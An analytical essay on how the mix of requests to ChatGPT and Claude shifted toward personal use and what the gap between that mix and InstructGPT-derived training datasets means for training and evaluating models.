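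The growth of personal use accounts for some of the other changes in the mix. About 56% of work messages in the 2025 study were Doing, which implies that about 32% of non-work messages were too. At those rates, a 20-point shift from work to non-work messages would lower Doing's share by about 5 points. That share fell by 11 points between July 2024 and June 2025, so the shift explains a little under half of the drop.

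In Signals, work fell from 51.6% of messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that Signals and the study are not directly comparable, so 32.2% does not show a recovery from the study's 27%. In the summer of 2024, the work share was already more than four points higher in Signals than in the study. Sampling may be the reason, since the study underweighted long conversations and work conversations may tend to be longer.

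Nobody knows what share of InstructGPT prompts OpenAI's classifier would label as work. The share might not be close to 100%, even though InstructGPT's customers were mostly developing products, because the classifier labels a message by whether it looks like part of someone's job. If a developer testing a children's app asked for a story about a bear, the classifier would probably label the prompt non-work.

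### The cohort analysis

To find out whether newcomers caused the rise in personal use, Chatterji and colleagues divided users into cohorts by when they started using ChatGPT. The earliest cohort contains everyone who had first used it by the end of June 2024. At the start of the comparison, this cohort was almost the whole user base, so its non-work share was nearly the same as the overall share. The two shares would later diverge if newcomers behaved differently.

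The rise in the overall non-work share has two parts:

rise = (E₁ − E₀) + w × (N₁ − E₁)

E₀ and E₁ are the earliest group's non-work shares at the start and end, N₁ is the newcomers' non-work share at the end, and w is the proportion of messages that newcomers send by then. The first part measures change within the earliest group, and the second measures the effect of newcomers differing from that group.

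Later cohorts had higher non-work shares, but non-work use also rose within every cohort, and the earliest group's share stayed very close to the overall one. The researchers conclude that existing users account for most of the rise. They don't give the cohorts' exact shares in the text, so the 70% in this example is invented. If the earliest group had reached 70% when the overall share was 73%, existing users would account for 17 points of the 20-point rise.

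The conclusion seems right, but a cohort's average can change without anyone in it developing new interests. If an employer buys company accounts, its staff may move their work messages there, outside OpenAI's sample, while still using their own accounts to plan holidays. Programmers who move to Codex have the same effect.

Such moves probably explain only part of the change. If work messages had grown as fast as non-work messages, people would have sent about 1,710 million a day within the sample in June 2025, instead of 716 million. For such moves to explain the whole shift, people would have had to send the difference, nearly a billion work messages a day, outside the sample, which is more than they sent within it.

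### New habits or a better product

The cohort analysis shows that newcomers weren't the main cause, but existing users could have changed because of new habits or new features. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew in every cohort. They attribute this to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

Image tools had only a small direct effect on the non-work share of messages. Multimedia rose from 2% to about 7% of messages over the study period. Even if all of those messages were non-work, leaving them out would reduce the rise in the non-work share only from 20 percentage points to 19. This calculation doesn't account for people who came back to make an image and then asked other non-work questions, such as what to have for dinner.

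OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* has some direct evidence on habits. It reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence of changing habits than it seems, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can never fall. Someone with fixed habits, who asks about tax once a year and about presents at Christmas, would still have tried more kinds of task after six months than after one.

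The sample also consists of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to the end of May. Only accounts created in the first six or seven weeks could have been six months old by then.

Later cohorts had higher non-work shares than earlier ones, even though they had had less practice. This suggests that personal use grew mainly because of something that changed for everybody at about the same time, rather than because users gained practice. That could be the product or common knowledge of what it could do. By 2025, a new user had probably heard from friends that ChatGPT could suggest a recipe or explain a rash, which somebody who joined in 2022 had to find out alone.

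Even the full cohort data could not fully settle why the mix changed. A message's date is always the user's sign-up date plus the time since sign-up, so the effects of these three can't be separated without further assumptions.

### Who the users are

The user base changed after mid-2024. According to Rijo, people with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share sent by adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%.

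Both changes should have pushed the mix the opposite way. Chatterji and colleagues found that people with typically feminine names were relatively more likely to send Writing messages, yet Writing's share fell. They also found that only about 23% of messages from users under 26 were for work, and that this share rose with age until 66, so an older user base should send a larger share of work messages. The over-65s are an exception, but they sent only 2.7% of messages in September 2026. In the 2025 study, the share of messages for work fell in every age group, which is further evidence that existing users changed.

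Occupation matters more for the comparison with InstructGPT. Chatterji and colleagues matched a subset of users to publicly available information about their jobs:

| Occupation | Share of messages for work |
|---|---|
| Computer-related | 57% |
| Management and business | 50% |
| Engineering and science | 48% |
| Other professional | 44% |
| Non-professional | 40% |

These shares are higher than the overall figure, so people whose jobs can be found online are probably not typical users. But the differences between occupations still suggest that moving from developers to the general public would lower the work share by perhaps 10 to 17 points. Even people in computer-related jobs, who are probably the most like InstructGPT's customers, sent 43% of their messages for purposes other than work. A chat window would apparently have produced a lot of personal use even if all the users had still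 been developers.

The same data suggests that InstructGPT's users had little to do with the lack of code in its prompts. Technical Help made up 37% of the work messages from people in computer-related jobs, or about 21% of all their messages. Not all of that is code, but the share is still far above the "tiny minority" in InstructGPT's data. Developers wanted help with code once a chatbot could provide it, so the product more likely explains the difference.

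### Paying users

The share of messages for work varies even more by subscription than by occupation. In the Signals data for September 2026, work made up 24.7% of messages on the Free plan, 42.4% on Go, the cheapest paid plan, 50.8% on Plus and 68.1% on Pro.

Given these shares and the overall figure of 32.2%, Free must have supplied between 58% and 83% of messages. The low end assumes that every paid message came from Go, and the high end that every one came from Pro. The overall mix therefore mostly reflects people who pay nothing.

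Paying users' purposes seem closer to those of the API customers of 2021. This is to be expected, because people who use a chatbot to earn money have more reason to pay for it. It doesn't mean that paying makes people work more, or that Pro users send the same kinds of request as InstructGPT's customers did. According to OpenAI's documentation, the plan file in the first version of Signals separates only work from non-work, so we can't use it to tell whether Pro users ask for more advertisements or more code.

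### What happened on Claude

Claude's uses also became more varied. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the ten most common O*NET tasks had fallen from 24% of Claude.ai conversations in its November 2025 sample to 19% in a week in February. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to coding moving to its API, especially through Claude Code, and part to a different mix of uses, including more casual requests from people who had recently signed up.

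ChatGPT's work messages changed in a similar way. Search Engine Journal reports that across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities fell from an average of 56.0% of each country's work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The growth of personal use can't explain that fall, because the figures exclude personal messages. People must have spread their work requests over more activities.

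The change in purpose was quite different, though:

| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Work (by subtraction) | 46% | 46% |

Between the two months, the share of Claude use that was personal rose by seven percentage points and the share that was coursework fell by seven, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. OpenAI's classifier has no separate label for coursework and would presumably count it as non-work. If coursework is counted that way, Claude's non-work share was 54% in both months, while ChatGPT's had risen steeply in 2024 and 2025.

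Anthropic also compared users by how long they had been on Claude. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were seven percentage points more likely to use it for work. Personal use made up 38% of conversations for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users.

Newcomers alone therefore can't explain the rise in personal use. Even replacing every year-old account with a new one would add only six points, and nothing like that happened in three months. The 38% for year-old accounts is also higher than November's average of 35% for all users. These users were already on Claude in November, when their personal share was presumably below average, so it probably rose too, as it did among ChatGPT's early users. The fall in coursework may account for some of that rise.

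OpenAI and Anthropic both find that people who started using their chatbots later use them more for personal purposes. OpenAI's study found little difference between early users and everyone else, and the early users also shifted towards personal requests over time. Anthropic found a larger difference on Claude, and suggests that people may learn with experience to give it harder tasks, including more work tasks.

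The ChatGPT result is better evidence about the effect of experience because it follows the same sign-up groups over a year, while Anthropic compared different people in a single week. Anthropic acknowledges that early users may have been programmers from the start, and that people who found Claude useless for their jobs may have left before that week. People may also use the two products differently, since a programmer could keep Claude for work and use ChatGPT for everything else.

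### Before mid-2024

No published series uses a single classifier for the whole period from 2021 to mid-2024. Doing made up between 62% and 73% of InstructGPT's prompts and about 46% of ChatGPT's messages by July 2024. It fell another 11 points over the following year. So between 58% and 70% of the total fall came before July 2024, although differences in how OpenAI collected and labelled the prompts may explain some of that earlier fall.

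New users may have mattered more in those years. In ChatGPT's first few months, about 80% of active users whose names could be classified had typically masculine names, so the user population was changing quickly even after the launch. The launch changed the product and the users on the same day, so even a continuous series could not separate those effects. OpenAI could come closer to separating them by comparing Playground prompts from 2023 with ChatGPT messages from the same months.

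WildChat's public conversations fill part of the gap, since they begin in April 2023 and anyone can label them with OpenAI's published classifier instructions. They overlap with the 2025 study by about a year, so researchers could first check whether WildChat's mix changed in step with ChatGPT's during that year, then use WildChat to study the year before. WildChat's chatbot used OpenAI's models through the API, presumably without ChatGPT's image and search tools. If its users shifted towards questions at the same rate as ChatGPT's users, those tools probably didn't cause the shift.

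LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only 2023, which is too short a period to show much of a trend. Neither collection covers 2021 or 2022, when the users changed from developers in the Playground to the public on ChatGPT.

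## What the difference meant for training

OpenAI reused InstructGPT data when it trained ChatGPT, but probably few of the reused prompts came from customers. The table of ten categories may have had more influence than the prompts, because other developers built datasets around it. There is some evidence that a model does better when its training prompts resemble the requests it later receives, but almost none of it concerns advice or emotional conversations.

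### What ChatGPT inherited

According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, trainers wrote conversations for the supervised step, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it had converted into dialogue.

The announcement doesn't specify which InstructGPT data this included. The supervised step needs example answers, which people had written only for InstructGPT's first step, where labelers also wrote most of the prompts. If OpenAI reused only that data, very few requests from customers were used directly to train ChatGPT. Some may have influenced it indirectly through the GPT-3.5 model OpenAI started from, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI trained that model.

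OpenAI trained the reward model on new conversations. Trainers chatted with the bot, OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random and generated several alternatives, and trainers ranked them. This was closer to real use than InstructGPT's single prompts, because the rankings covered replies in the middle of a conversation. But the trainers chose the subjects, and someone paid to chat with a bot is less likely to bring up their own divorce than to ask for a recipe or an explanation.

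OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. A wrong guess may be harder to spot when the request is about someone's marriage than when it is for a slogan.

### Datasets built on the ten categories

Databricks, a data and AI company, released a model called Dolly in March 2023. Databricks (2023) tested it on the abilities described in the InstructGPT paper and found that it could generate text, brainstorm and answer open questions.

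The company's employees then wrote a dataset for a later version. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, thousands of them took part, and the dataset has seven categories taken from InstructGPT: brainstorming, classification, closed QA, generation, extraction, open QA and summarization. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 15,011 records in eight categories. The seven categories from InstructGPT leave out chat and rewriting, which together made up 15% of its prompts.

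No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions and answers that Hugging Face published in 2023, copied the percentages too. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* gives these counts:

| Category | InstructGPT | No Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 4,560 |
| Open QA | 12.4% | 1,240 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 1,120 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 850 |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | 660 |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 420 |
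| Classification | 3.5% | 350 |
| Other | 3.5% | None |
| Coding | None | 350 |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | 260 |
| Extract | 1.9% | 190 |

Chat has ten more examples than an exact copy of InstructGPT's published shares would give it, presumably because those shares add up to only 99.9%. Coding replaced "other" and kept its 3.5% share. That is close to programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, but probably by coincidence.

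The No Robots annotators evidently worked to quotas. The 45.6% share for generation, which had described what a few thousand customers typed into a test page, became a target for people writing new prompts. This was reasonable in 2023, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the mix of requests to its chatbot, but it also copied the gaps in InstructGPT's data.

Later lists of categories added some of what was missing. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts instructions into 15 classes. Nine come from InstructGPT, and the other six are reasoning, maths, code, translation, role-playing and social norms. None of the 15 is for advice or emotional support, so a developer checking a dataset against the list would not notice if the dataset lacked either.

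### Real conversations in a newer recipe

Developers can now use public logs of real conversations. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as the models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the prompts used for reinforcement learning in two versions, one that reasons at length before it answers (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct):

| Kind of prompt | Think | Instruct |
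|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions, such as a word limit | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| Mathematics | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Coding | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The general chat prompts include 7,129 taken directly from WildChat for Think and 18,761 for Instruct, or 7% and 11% of the totals.

Mathematics and coding make up about half of the prompts for each version, while calculation and programming made up about 7% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. So although Olmo 3 uses real conversations, its mix is further from ChatGPT's in this respect than InstructGPT's was. These subjects are attractive mainly because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. The researchers also gave slightly more weight to mathematics and precise instructions because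 training on them seemed most effective in trial runs. Ouyang and colleagues had criticised academic datasets for favouring tasks that a computer can grade. Olmo 3's prompts also favour such tasks, but for better reasons, since these models are meant to be good at mathematics and code.

The WildChat prompts don't reflect WildChat's own mix either. The researchers kept only English prompts and removed those about mathematics and code, which they had covered elsewhere. They also found a lot of role play. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts. They kept at most ten prompts per character, much as OpenAI had capped each customer at 200.

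For the smaller Think model, they also dropped prompts that it could already answer correctly in more than 62.5% of attempts. This saved computing time but probably removed many simple everyday requests. A language model, rather than a person, scored the answers to open-ended chat prompts. So WildChat's users supplied some of the requests but had no more say in which answers counted as good than InstructGPT's customers did.

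The mix of tasks in other open datasets varies widely. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five sets of preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. Coding makes up all of one set and between 5.2% and 13.4% of the other four, in which mathematics ranges from 3.3% to 28.9%. Developers evidently don't agree on a standard mix, InstructGPT's or any other.

### Evidence that the mix matters

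InstructGPT beat models trained on the academic collections FLAN and T0 in nearly four out of five comparisons, partly because it alone had a reward model. Comparing FLAN and T0 with the model from InstructGPT's first step is more informative, because all three learned only by imitating example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls FLAN and T0 "slightly worse" than that model. That understates the gap, since labelers preferred the first-step model to FLAN about 70% of the time and to T0 about 73%.

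The comparison was fair to FLAN and T0 in one respect, because the researchers saved several versions of each during training and used the one that InstructGPT's reward model scored highest.

The first-step model was trained mostly on labelers' prompts, yet it beat FLAN and T0 on customers' requests. This is good evidence against training a general assistant on academic tasks alone, but much weaker evidence that the training prompts must have the same proportions of questions and requests for text as users' own prompts.

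InstructGPT's losses on academic tests may also reflect its prompt mix. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at translating from French to English and at SQuAD and DROP, two tests that ask questions about a supplied passage. Such questions, called closed QA, made up only 2.6% of the published mix, so training rarely rewarded that skill. Even with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, the model trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. But reinforcement learning might have caused similar losses with any mix of prompts.

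*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. It used one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to generate answers for two sets of preference data. One set used real prompts from LMSYS, the source of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other used synthetic prompts. It then compared the results of training on each set, using held-out LMSYS prompts as the test. Training on the real prompts produced a higher average reward and a higher win rate.

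The real prompts had an advantage because they resembled the test prompts, but this comparison needs to measure that advantage. Training a model on the sort of request it would receive did help. However, real and synthetic prompts can differ in wording, length and difficulty as well as subject, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the mix of tasks.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained small open models on about 7,500 WildChat prompts. They report that these prompts led to better chat performance than alternatives such as UltraChat, a synthetic dataset. Their main interest was in models that reason before answering, but they also trained ordinary RLHF models for comparison. These are the scores for one of those, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning:

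| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (average of three tests) | 18.5 | 35.8 |
| Creative writing | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| Less familiar facts (PopQA) | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 23.5 | 21.1 |

The average chat score nearly doubled, while the score for following precise instructions fell slightly. The tests are scored differently, so the sizes of these changes aren't strictly comparable. One of the chat tests, WildBench, also draws on WildChat, so the model had the advantage of being tested on prompts similar to its training data, as InstructGPT did when it was compared with FLAN and T0.

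Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their reasoning models with models trained to reason mainly on mathematics. These scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing. Training on mathematics evidently didn't make them good at everyday requests, although the two groups of models differed in more than their training prompts.

The mix of prompts is hard to vary without changing something else. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports better benchmark results from new mixtures with more information seeking and reasoning, and attributes them partly to the broader range of tasks. But the mixtures also contained more examples, which could have improved the results on their own. The Olmo 3 researchers chose a mix by testing rather than from theory. For the stage before reinforcement learning, they took the three mixes that had worked best for Instruct, tried each on Think and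 kept the best one.

### Evidence that training carries over

InstructGPT's ability to handle code and other languages suggests that training prompts don't have to match users' requests exactly. In one example, the researchers asked it what a list in a short Python function was for. InstructGPT explained this, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options instead of an answer, although it did answer the question in about half of its attempts.

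Ouyang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how common it was. They noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so RLHF could use the customers' English prompts to teach the model that a question calls for an answer, without having to teach it French or Python.

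The researchers tested InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which were seldom plain instructions. The results were much the same as on prompts written for InstructGPT, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is evidence that a change in prompt style need not matter much. But both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's API customers, who probably wanted similar things from both models.

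Another experiment tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of new labelers. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained the models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose rankings they had trained on. The drop is small, but the experiment used new labelers with the same kinds of request. The averages could also hide large differences between categories, such as good predictions for advertisements and poor ones for advice.

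Some of what carries over is undesirable. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, a preference that makes sense for difficult questions had spread to an easy one. The mistake is obvious with a pumpkin, but it would be harder to spot in an answer about whether a symptom needs a doctor.

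### Why advice and emotional conversations remain untested

The comparison with FLAN and T0 reveals little about advice because only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for it. If InstructGPT's win rate on those prompts had been 50 points lower, its overall win rate would have fallen by only

0.039 × 50 ≈ 2 points

which is less than the margin of error of 4 points. The labelers' checks for harmful advice don't help either, because such answers were too rare to show significant differences between models.

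Code and translation are also poor guides to evaluating advice. A labeler who knows Python can run a function to test it, and one who reads French can check a French story. Labelers can't check advice to leave a job this way, and the outcome may not be clear for months. They can rank two answers by how sensible they sound without knowing which would have helped.

Emotional conversations differ even more from the cases where InstructGPT's training carried over. The habit of following instructions transferred to code and French, but a message such as "I'm feeling kind of down today" doesn't contain an instruction. The reward model also scored each answer separately, while the effects of emotional support may develop over weeks. A series of kind replies that each score well could still make someone dependent on the chatbot and encourage them to stop calling their friends.

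The later experiments don't fill this gap. Bhaskar and colleagues' seven main tests cover chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge. The chat tests probably include some requests for advice, but an average score doesn't show how the models handled them.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two reward models on the same number of rankings, with requests for advice making up 4% of the prompts for one and 12% for the other. They could then ask people who had sought advice to choose between two answers to their own questions, and see which reward model predicted their choices better. If the two models predicted equally well, the shortage of advice requests in InstructGPT's prompts probably mattered little. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether they still preferred the answer they had chosen.

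### How the mix affects a test score

The mix of prompts also matters when developers test a model, because an average depends on how often each kind of request appears:

overall win rate = Σ share of each kind of request × win rate on that kind

Suppose a model's answers beat a competitor's 80% of the time when people ask for something to be produced, 60% when they ask a question and 70% otherwise. These win rates are invented, but the share of prompts in each category comes from the earlier comparison of the two sets, with brainstorming counted as producing something.

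| Kind of request | Invented win rate | InstructGPT's mix | ChatGPT's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing something | 80% | 73.0% | 40% |
| Questions | 60% | 15.0% | 49% |
| Everything else | 70% | 11.9% | 11% |
| Overall win rate | | About 76% | About 69% |

The overall win rate falls by almost seven points although the model hasn't changed. If brainstorming prompts count as questions instead, the win rate on InstructGPT's mix is about 74%, and it falls by between four and five points.

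A fall of that size would rarely change which model a developer preferred. The fall is small because the invented win rates are only 20 points apart. If the model won 21% of comparisons on questions, its overall win rate would be about 70% on InstructGPT's mix but only 50% on ChatGPT's. A developer who tested it only on InstructGPT's mix would think it clearly better than its competitor, even though ChatGPT's users would find the two equally good.

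Testing a model on the same mix of requests that users send wouldn't protect people with rare requests. If the model lost every comparison on the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection, instead of winning 70%, its overall win rate would fall by only 1.3 points. Developers would therefore need to test such conversations separately.

Publishing a win rate for each category would let others recalculate the average for their own users. The result would still be approximate, because the requests within a category can differ between groups of users. "Who built the statue of liberty?" and a question about a child's rash fall into the same category, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.
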